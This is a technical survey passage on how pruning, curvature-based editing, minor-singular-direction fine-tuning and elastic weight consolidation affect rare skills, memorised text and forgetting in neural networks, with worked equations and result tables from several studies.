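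The link between frequency and pruning damage was clearer in medical images. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions. The most common X-ray label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. It generally took less pruning for rarer conditions to lose a fifth of their score than for common ones, although there were exceptions. The researchers suggest that the network has many redundant features for common diseases and only a few pathways for rare ones, but they did not test this explanation.

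In one X-ray network, counting active units would have missed the damage from pruning, because the units were active more often after pruning, even though the network's performance had collapsed. Before pruning, 58.4% of the activations in the examined layer were close to zero. After magnitude pruning had deleted 95% of the weights, only 3.4% were.

### Small weights and difficult tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue that small weights in language models hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. They deleted the smallest weights and made tasks harder, for example by offering more answer options or fewer worked examples. The model Vicuna-7B could lose up to 14% of its weights with no drop on a broad multiple-choice exam when the prompt contained five worked examples, but not when it contained none.

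Some of this pattern may come from the scoring. Yin and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy, without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 75% with two options per question and 62.5% with four. If pruning destroys half of its knowledge, the scores fall to 62.5% and 43.75%, relative drops of 17% and 30%. The relative drop is almost twice as large on the four-option test, although the model has lost the same knowledge in both cases.

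A second experiment bears more directly on selective updating. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, in four ways:

- training all the weights
- holding the small weights fixed at their original values
- deleting the small weights for good
- deleting them and then letting them grow back

The two versions that kept the original values did better than the two that deleted them. Letting deleted weights grow back did not make up the loss, so the original values mattered in addition to the extra room for learning. Freezing the smallest 90% of the weights did not hurt performance on three easier tasks, nor did freezing the smallest 70% on three harder ones.

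This suggests doing the opposite of freezing the major parts and training the rest, since the small weights could stay frozen with little effect on learning new tasks. However, the experiment did not measure whether the model retained old tasks. Difficult questions are also not necessarily rare, since a model may meet them all the time.

Results on newer models suggest that a pruned model can score lower on a skill but still perform it occasionally, although Yin and colleagues call the damage irreparable. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) gave original and pruned models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each mathematics or coding problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, kept 92.8% of its single-attempt accuracy after losing half of its experts. With enough attempts, it still solved about as many problems as before pruning.

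After losing 80% of its experts, the model needed 1,319 attempts per problem on a mathematics competition to reach a level that the original reached in 20. The result also depends on which parts are removed. When Song and Zheng halved the number of hidden units inside each expert, which left a model of nearly the same total size, it solved fewer than half as many problems as the original, even with many attempts. That model also used fewer weights per token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing experts rather than hidden units.

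### Random damage has the same victims

These findings fit the idea that low-scoring weights store rare or difficult skills. They also fit a simpler explanation, that such skills are fragile and any damage removes them first. Deleting weights at random, regardless of their scores, can help distinguish between these explanations. Hooker and colleagues pruned only by magnitude, and Yin and colleagues did not include random deletion in any of their difficulty settings. Khalid and colleagues did include it, and classification of rarer diseases again tended to fail earlier, although random deletion quickly harmed every class.

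In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with eight language models of up to 32 billion parameters. They damaged the models at random by adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing units and removing layers. They also compressed them with two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and with GPTQ, which stores weights at lower precision.

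Pruning tended to remove rare facts first. Among capital cities that the intact model knew, those that appeared more often with their country in a large collection of text survived more pruning, with a median correlation of 0.42. For science questions, survival had a correlation of 0.38 with the frequency of the answer. The correlation was only 0.08 for codes that the model just had to look up in the prompt, so frequency seems to matter mainly when the model must recall something.

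But short-answer tasks also failed in nearly the same order whichever kind of random damage Wang and Bagci used, with a median correlation of 0.90. The orders under compression and random damage matched almost as closely, with a correlation of 0.875. How well a fact survived random damage also predicted its survival under Wanda pruning better than the frequency of the answer did (0.69 against 0.36).

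Deleting low-scoring weights barely changed the order in which facts were lost, which suggests that these weights are not a special store for rare knowledge. The early loss of rare facts is therefore little evidence of where the network stores them. Importance scores are still useful because they let engineers delete more weights before performance collapses.

Wang and Bagci offer another explanation, based on the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. When the margin is small, a small disturbance can change the answer. The intact model's average margin on a task accounted for about 63% of the variation in how early each task failed. The shared order of failure did not extend reliably to long answers, such as code and step-by-step reasoning, and under GPTQ it differed from model to model.

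### How a long tail of skills hides in an average

The 2023 hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues, with its discrete skills and power-law frequencies, makes it possible to calculate how much an average can hide. If skill $k$ is the $k$-th most common, the share of inputs that need it is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill cuts the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the inputs that need it. A network with the $n$ most common skills then has an average loss of about

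$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The average falls smoothly as $n$ grows, even though the network learns each skill abruptly. When $n$ shrinks, the formula describes a network that loses its rarest skills first.

Michaud and colleagues' artificial task had 500 subtasks and an $\alpha$ of 0.4, which means the 400 rarest subtasks make up only about 6% of the inputs. Each answer is either 0 or 1, so a network that had lost all 400 (four fifths of its skills) and had to guess at them would still be right about 97% of the time.

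Real language models fit this pattern less neatly. Michaud and colleagues grouped a model's predictions into candidate skills and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that many of these groups do not correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent of one another. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theoretical model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training. The point about averages depends only on there being a long tail of rare behaviours.

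### Keeping one skill and deleting the rest

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied skills that build on one another. They also tried to prune a network so that it kept one skill and lost the others, which directly tests whether skills occupy separate units.

The inputs were strings of zeros and ones. Each simple subtask had its own group of bits, and the network had to determine whether that group contained an odd or even number of ones. Switches at the start of the string specified the subtask. If several switches were on, the network had to do this for all the corresponding groups combined.

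The combined skill was very hard to learn without also training on the simple subtasks. With four groups of four bits, 27 of 40 networks trained on both learned it within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained only on the combined task did. A rarely used skill may therefore depend on simpler ones that the network uses far more often.

For the pruning test, they trained networks on two families of skills, each with three simple subtasks and their combination. The aim was to keep the first combination and remove the second. They scored each unit $g$ by deleting it, along with all its incoming and outgoing weights, and measuring the change in average loss on the skill they wanted to keep:

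$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\big]\,\right|$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, and $\theta_{-g}$ is the weights with unit $g$ deleted. Units were then deleted in order of score, lowest first.

As Michaud and colleagues pruned the networks, accuracy on the wanted skill soon fell. A thousand steps of further training restored it at higher sparsity. That was too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. But they could often restore some accuracy on the unwanted skill too, even after deleting as many units as they could without losing the wanted one. The two skills shared units, but how many they shared varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill.

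Regularisation before pruning made the split much cleaner. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted skill while adding a penalty called the group lasso to the loss:

$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

A group lasso penalty adds the length of each unit's weight vector to the training loss. Its pull towards zero does not weaken as the vector gets shorter, so units that contribute little shrink until they vanish, while useful ones survive because removing them would raise the loss. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could delete more units without harming the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one however many units they deleted. Ordinary forgetting may explain part of this, because the extra training used only the wanted skill.

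The method worked less well on a language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code, estimating each neuron's score from gradients. Regularising the model first made the loss rise more slowly during pruning, but pruning straight away and then retraining seemed more efficient overall. After moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, so scoring had evidently not isolated a separate set of "non-Python" neurons.

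Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate the skills. They also did not fully tune the language-model experiments. They tested the pruned model only on Python, so it is unknown which of its other skills survived or whether regularisation would have affected them.

### Why low-scoring weights are not free space

A part of a network may have been in use even if deleting it harms no skill. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads, which fetch information from earlier words, raise the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John". Gupta and colleagues removed heads whose direct contribution to Mary's lead was 0.5 points and measured how far the lead fell.

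Removing the heads did not reduce the answer's lead in Pythia-410M, because other heads that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less once the signal was weaker. In Pythia-12B, which is about thirty times larger, the lead fell by 0.38 points. The removed heads looked unused in the small model's output because other heads had compensated for their removal. An engineer who then overwrote those other heads too could lose the skill.

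A part can also look redundant because the benchmark doesn't test what it does. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes pruning attention heads that looked redundant on a language benchmark. The models kept their performance on that benchmark but reproduced far fewer memorised passages word for word, which may be welcome, for example for privacy. Random pruning sometimes removed more memorised text, but badly damaged the models' general ability to predict language.

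Pruning also tests only the effect of setting weights to zero, which is a very small change for a weight of 0.01. Training on a new task could raise the same weight to 0.5, making its effect on every old input that reaches it fifty times as large. A network that still works after its small weights are deleted may therefore perform worse on old inputs when new training makes those weights large.

An engineer who reuses low-scoring weights should test the old skills after the new training, measuring each important rare skill separately. Repeating the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether retraining low-scoring weights does less damage to old skills than retraining random ones.

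## Splitting weights by loss curvature into shared and narrowly used directions

Choosing which units to freeze is difficult when common and rare behaviours share units. The behaviours may still be separable along directions that combine many units. Suppose a number $a$ carries a common behaviour, a number $b$ carries a rare one, and two units output $a+b$ and $a-b$. Both behaviours use both units, so no choice of units separates them. But adding the two outputs gives $2a$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $2b$.

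A direction in weight space is a fixed pattern of change across many weights, such as raising one weight by 2 while lowering another by 1. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions that separate memorised text, which a model can recite word for word, from text it handles with general skills. Reciting a memorised passage is an extreme case of a rare behaviour, since it matters on hardly any inputs.

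The directions are sorted by loss curvature. Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance $d$ along a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$. A direction is "major" if the loss, averaged over a large sample of text, is sensitive to changes along it.

### How K-FAC finds the directions

A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights. A full description of the loss curvature over those weights needs a number for every pair, or a trillion numbers. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) approximates this with two matrices of a million numbers each.

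Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, a language model with publicly available training text. At each token they recorded the activations $a$ entering a weight matrix and the gradients $g$, which give how fast the loss changes with each of the matrix's outputs. They then averaged the products of these numbers:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad F \approx G \otimes A$$

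$F$ is the Fisher information, extended from single weights to pairs of weights, and $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies every entry of $A$. The approximation treats the activations and the gradients as unrelated. The loss used to compute $g$ is measured on next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labelled data.

The matrices $A$ and $G$ can each be broken down into perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue. An eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ is a pattern of incoming activations, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the pattern's mean squared strength. An eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ is a pattern of outputs, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that pattern. Each pair of patterns defines a direction in weight space that maps the input $v_j$ to the output $u_i$, and the curvature along that direction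 is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. An input pattern that seldom occurs usually has a small $\mu_j$, even if much depends on it when it does occur.

The original weight matrix $W$ can be rewritten in these patterns without losing anything:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

To edit the model, the researchers ranked the pairs by curvature, $\lambda_i\mu_j$, and kept the highest-ranked ones until they held a chosen share of the total. They set the coefficients $C_{ij}$ of the other pairs to zero. For example, if $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 3, 2 and 0.5. Keeping 60% of the total requires only the first pair, which holds 69%. The ranking ignores the size of $C_{ij}$, so the edit can delete a large coefficient if its pair has low curvature.

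### Why sharp memories end up in flat directions

K-FAC averages curvature over many examples, so directions that matter for only a few memorised ones can be among the flattest. This is consistent with earlier research that linked individual memorised examples to sharp curvature, because a small change to the weights can ruin the model's exact recall of them.

Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 examples, and the loss on each has a curvature of 10 along that example's own direction and 0 along the other examples' directions. The average curvature along each of these directions is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A shared direction with a curvature of 1 on every example has an average curvature of 1, so it ranks far above them, even though each example is ten times as sensitive along its own direction.

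Merullo and colleagues write that the directions belonging to single examples largely cancel in the average. "Dilute" would be more accurate, because contributions to the Fisher information are squares and can't be negative. The argument also holds only if the memories use different directions. If 500 of the 1,000 examples shared a direction, its average curvature would be 5, which would rank it above the general-purpose direction.

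### What deleting the flat directions removed

Before editing anything, the researchers compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated directions across the curvature ranking. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth by curvature 26% more strongly. These differences are too small for a clean split, since both kinds of text activate directions at both ends of the ranking.

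They then edited the MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in the two matrices that read from the residual stream. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. In a second test, the model had to produce the last eight tokens of famous historical quotes.

They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. The other edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which also writes a matrix as a sum of paired input and output patterns:

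$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Here the patterns come from the weights, without any data. The matrix scales pattern $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and the edit deletes the pairs with the smallest singular values.

| Edit | Memorised passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Flattest directions deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
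| Smallest singular directions deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

All three edits raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so they did some general harm. The curvature edit suppressed the quotes much better than BalancedSubnet, which had learned from other passages. But the SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit without measuring curvature. In a smaller, one-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotes, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit.

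The results support the idea that recitation depends on weak or narrowly used directions, but it is less clear whether curvature is needed to find those directions. Neither comparison deletes directions at random. The researchers also used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, and they warn that memorised content may return if the model is trained further.

The curvature edit worked better than the SVD edit in a vision transformer, a network that classifies images. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of its training images, so the network could learn those labels only by memorising them. Before editing, it gave the memorised label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Both edits reduced memorised answers to 3.5%, but the network gave the true label for 66.5% of the images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. Removing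 the flat directions with the curvature edit also improved accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Which skills depended on the flat directions

In the language model, the same edit damaged useful skills. Merullo and colleagues report how much of its original score the model kept on several kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
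| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model's accuracy on one set of trivia questions fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when it answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it had the relevant article. Its accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

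Accuracy also tended to fall more on less common facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. The ranking of facts by frequency is rough because it comes from an earlier model trained on different text.

Wang and Bagci's results on random damage suggest another explanation, that rare facts are fragile and any edit would remove them first. Comparing the curvature edit with BalancedSubnet partly tests this. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but kept 90% of the model's score on school mathematics problems, compared with 66% for the curvature edit. It did much worse on other tasks. For example, it cut the model's accuracy at sorting words from 13.6% to 0.4%, while the curvature edit left that accuracy unchanged. The two edits therefore harmed different skills, but BalancedSubnet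 was designed to spare ordinary text, so its results don't show what random damage of the same size would do.

It is unclear why arithmetic depends on flat directions. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, and Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Changing the weights along a flat direction has little effect on the loss on average, so such a direction can carry a rare skill, a memorised passage or a specialised calculation.

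### The split depends on the layer and the data

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test in ResNet-20, a network small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher information without the K-FAC approximation. They trained it to sort small photographs into ten classes. They also added 500 images of pure noise with random labels, about 1% of the training set, and trained until the network got every training image right. They then kept only the top directions in one layer at a time.

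In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions was enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cut-off separated them.

In a second experiment, the researchers mislabelled 10% of the photographs. In the third-to-last layer, the top directions favoured the correctly labelled photographs when the researchers computed the Fisher information from those photographs alone. The split was much weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. The method therefore worked best when they already knew which examples the network had memorised. An engineer working with a large language model generally would not know this.

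Another result fits the averaging explanation less well. Bernstein and colleagues measured how much each training image contributed to each direction in the first layer. The noise images contributed mostly to the flat end, as expected, but the wrongly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion at both ends, even though keeping only the top directions affected them differently.

In another experiment, small transformers were trained to infer a rule from a few worked examples. Early in training, the models could handle new rules, but they later memorised the rules in the training set and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the top directions in one MLP block recovered about half of the lost ability, but made the models worse at the memorised rules. The same edit to the attention layer beside it made them worse at both new and memorised rules.

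Flat directions can also contain useful features that are merely weak. Bernstein and colleagues show this in a simple linear model with $r$ informative features and $d$ noise features, each with a variance of 1. The model fits $n$ training examples, some of them with wrong labels. An informative feature gets mixed up with the noise if its variance $\mu^2$ is too small:

$$\mu^2 < 1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

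With 100 noise features and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5, so deleting the flat directions would also damage a feature with a variance of 1.3. With $n - r = 10{,}000$, the threshold falls to 1.1, so the feature can be distinguished from the noise. When few labels were wrong, deleting any directions made predictions worse.

Every informative feature in this model is present in every example, so extending the argument to rare features is a guess. A feature of size 5 that appears in 1% of examples has a mean square of only 0.25, so it would probably be lost among the noise, even though it is much larger than the noise when it appears.

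### Training only the minor singular directions

To add a skill, an engineer could leave the major directions alone and train the minor ones. Most methods that do this use singular directions, which take little compute to find and require no old data. They are an imperfect substitute for curvature, because a matrix can scale a pattern strongly even if that pattern rarely occurs.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how much of a weight matrix's Fisher sensitivity lies in its top singular directions. In the first attention layer of three language models, a block of these directions making up 5% of the matrix accounted for about 20% of the squared gradients, a measure of that sensitivity. This is four times the block's proportional share, but about 80% of the sensitivity lies outside it.

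*MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early method of this kind. It builds on LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. LoRA starts with one thin matrix random and the other at zero, while MiLoRA starts both from the weight matrix's smallest singular directions and freezes the rest of that matrix. MiLoRA does not constrain later updates to those directions.

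Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on mathematics with MiLoRA, LoRA and PiSSA, and measured how far its predictions on Wikipedia text had moved from the original model's. This "forgetting loss" was 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA, which trains the largest singular directions. MiLoRA also scored highest on mathematics, averaging 40.7% on two tests, against 38.7% for LoRA and 37.0% for PiSSA.

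Choosing the smallest directions may have had little effect on learning. In a shorter run, starting from the smallest directions gave 64.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 63.2% for random directions and 60.7% for the largest, so most of the difference came from avoiding the largest. The ranking also depended on the training settings, since PiSSA beat MiLoRA by almost seven points under the settings PiSSA's designers had used.

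Wang and colleagues describe the minor directions as holding "noisy or long-tail information". If so, MiLoRA trains the part of the matrix that contains rare knowledge. Losing that knowledge would hardly change an average over Wikipedia text.

### Where reinforcement learning moves the weights

Some training methods avoid the major directions without an explicit constraint to do so. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones.

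The researchers rebuilt each weight matrix from its largest singular directions and called the biggest entries in the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance. It also rotated the top singular directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

Rounding explains part of this pattern. Models store weights at limited precision, so a tiny update can change a small weight but disappear when added to a large one. The structure of the original weights also seems to influence the updates. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights inside some layers without changing the model's outputs, the positions that training changed in those layers no longer matched those in an ordinary run.

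They also restricted reinforcement learning to chosen weights. Training only the principal half slowed the model's progress and gave the worst results. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, gave results close to those from training all the weights. They tracked mathematics scores and the model's distance from its starting point, so the experiment shows which weights can support new learning but not whether old skills survive.

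### Does avoiding the major directions improve retention?

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, tested retention directly. Their method, Subspace Tuning, freezes the top 99% of each matrix's singular directions. If $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the protected output and input patterns and $\Delta W$ is the update that training would normally make, the method applies

$$\Delta W' = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - V_kV_k^\top)$$

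The left factor removes any change to the output along a protected output pattern, and the right factor removes any change to the matrix's response to a protected input pattern. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this leaves 41 unprotected patterns on each side, so an update has 41 × 41, or 1,681, adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The projection has to come last. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can push an update back into the protected directions. Chavan and colleagues showed this by training a small model on eight simple facts and measuring how much its loss rose on unrelated sentences:

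- Ordinary training raised the loss by 13.0.
- Projecting only the gradient raised it by 0.72, but 69% of the weight change still fell in protected directions.
- Projecting both the gradient and the update kept all change out of the protected directions, but raised the loss by 3.28.
- Projecting only the update also kept all change out, and raised the loss by 0.13.

The third result shows that staying in the minor directions doesn't guarantee retention. The size of the steps taken there also matters.

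In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on four subjects. Its old skills were measured by its average score on five tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The basic method fixes the protected directions at the start. A "refreshed" version recalculates them every ten steps, which opens up new directions as the weights change.

| New subject | Score before training | Ordinary fine-tuning: new score, change in old skills | Subspace Tuning: new score, change in old skills | Refreshed: new score, change in old skills |
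|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6, −25.5 | 80.1, −1 to −2 | 84.0, −0.8 |
| Finance | 70.5 | 72.3, −57.3 | 73.0, +1.3 | 75.3, −5.3 |
| Pathology | 78.3 | 80.4, −46.3 | 77.3, −3.8 | 82.1, −8.7 |
| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9, −44.7 | 72.4, −2.1 | 76.6, −9.8 |

The model kept clearly more of its old skills here when training avoided the major directions. After ordinary fine-tuning on pathology, its programming score fell from 91.5% to 0.6%, while Subspace Tuning kept it at 90.9%. But in pathology and medicine, the basic version of Subspace Tuning left the model slightly worse at the new subject than before training, so in those cases it kept old skills without learning new ones. The refreshed version learned both subjects but lost nine or ten points on old skills.

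Protecting more directions generally helped. *OPLoRA* (2025) describes a related method that keeps LoRA's updates at right angles to the top singular directions. Chavan and colleagues found that the method lost 18 to 26 points on old skills with its original settings, which protect 16 to 128 directions per matrix. Protecting 99% of the directions reduced the losses to between 1.8 and 11.0 points.

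These comparisons don't show whether it matters which directions are frozen or only how many. With so few adjustable numbers, the model might keep its old skills no matter which directions stayed free. Freezing an equally large random set would help settle this.

Results on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, were weaker. For science, the researchers had to reduce the protected share to 90% before the model could learn the task, and old skills fell by 5.7 points, compared with 5.5 under ordinary fine-tuning. When they taught the model to use software tools, Subspace Tuning cut the average loss from 11.3 points to 5.6. But the model's score on a test of everyday common sense fell from 80.5% to 65.5%, compared with 74.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The average did not reveal this larger loss, just as overall accuracy did not reveal the damage to atypical images under pruning.

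A milder approach is to penalise changes to the major directions without forbidding them. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports small benefits from this. After mathematics training, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.7 points on unrelated tests with the penalty and 1.4 with ordinary fine-tuning.

Researchers also disagree about which parts should stay fixed. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) proposes training all the singular values but only selected singular vectors. This changes the strength of every existing pattern while keeping most of the patterns themselves fixed. *ReCoLoRA* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to Subspace Tuning, training the principal directions first and using the remaining capacity later. It argues that randomly placed updates can fit the new task while interfering with old behaviour.

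### What protecting the major directions leaves exposed

Together, these results suggest that protecting only the high-curvature directions would leave narrow skills unprotected. If recalling facts and doing arithmetic depend on flat directions, confining all new learning to those directions puts both skills at risk. This is an inference, because Merullo and colleagues deleted flat directions rather than training them, and Chavan and colleagues protected singular directions rather than high-curvature ones.

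With the earlier numbers, moving a distance of 1 along one memorised example's direction raises the average loss by only ½ × 0.01, or 0.005. But the loss on that example rises by ½ × 10, or 5, which makes the correct answer about 150 times less likely. A penalty based on averaged Fisher information, such as the one in elastic weight consolidation, would barely resist this change.

One result counts against the inference. Arithmetic was among the skills most damaged by deleting flat directions, but Qwen3-8B kept its score of about 95% on school mathematics problems under the basic version of Subspace Tuning. The minor singular directions may differ from the flat ones, or training may have disturbed them less than deletion would.

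Refreshed training on finance damaged some skills much more than others. The mathematics score was almost unchanged, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 60.1% to 40.4%. The average loss across the five tests was 5.3 points. The drop in science doesn't show that rare facts were lost, because those questions require reasoning as well as knowledge.

An engineer who knows which narrow skill matters could measure curvature on a sample that contains more examples of it. If the skill's share of the sample rose from 1% to 50%, the average curvature of a direction that only this skill uses would rise fiftyfold. Bernstein and colleagues found that changing the data changed which directions ranked highest, which makes this approach plausible.

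## How elastic weight consolidation protects the weights an old task depends on

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets every weight change during new training, but adds a penalty for changing the weights that an old task depends on. A weight is "major" here if the old task is sensitive to it, as measured by its Fisher information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the method in 2016. Earlier researchers had used similar penalties in small models, but EWC was the first to scale them by the Fisher information.

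The idea comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way for months while it learns other things. If researchers erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare their penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. They expect the network can still learn a new task, because many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, and one that suits the new task probably lies close to the old weights.

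### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. After task A, Bayes' rule gives a probability for every possible setting of the weights $\theta$, called the posterior. This posterior then serves as the starting point, or prior, for task B:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

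The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, which can be computed from the new data alone. The second term contains everything the network learned from task A. That term is too complicated to store exactly, so EWC approximates the posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old weights $\theta^*_A$.

The loss on task A has no slope at its minimum, so only its curvature matters nearby. With $N_A$ training examples and Fisher information $F_i$ for weight $i$, this gives

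$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i N_A F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2 + \text{constant}$$

This step ignores interactions between weights and assumes that the network predicts task A almost perfectly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also replace $N_A$ with an adjustable number $\lambda$, which sets how much the old task counts. During training on task B, the network then minimises

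$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

For example, suppose that a weight $w$ has an old value of 0 and that the new task pulls it towards 1, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}Fw^2$ and setting the slope to zero gives a final value of

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda F}$$

| Fisher information | Final value, λ = 100 | Final value, λ = 9,000 |
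|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

In the earlier three-unit example, the outgoing weights of the units active on 90% and 1% of inputs had Fisher values of 0.9 and 0.01. With $\lambda = 100$, the common unit's weight hardly moves, while the rare unit's weight moves halfway to its new value. That move raises the average loss on the old task by only 0.00125, but it raises the loss on inputs that activate the rare unit by 0.125.

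Raising $\lambda$ to 9,000 protects the rare unit's weight as strongly as $\lambda = 100$ protected the common unit's. But a weight that the old task barely uses, with a Fisher information of 0.0001, then moves only about halfway to the value the new task needs.

### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each task used the same images with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. The network trained on one task at a time and never returned to an earlier one.

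With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. An equal penalty on every weight slowed the forgetting, but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the second task. With EWC, the network learned the second task without forgetting the first, and its error rate grew only modestly as more tasks followed. Previous methods had worked reasonably well on at most two shuffles.

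The equal penalty is a useful control because it shows that slowing all learning isn't enough to protect the old task. A stricter control would keep the same penalties but assign them to weights at random.

To test whether the network used separate weights for different tasks, the researchers also measured how much the Fisher information for two tasks overlapped in each layer. When the tasks differed only in a small central square of pixels, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the tasks used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output. EWC therefore doesn't require a separate part of the network for each task.

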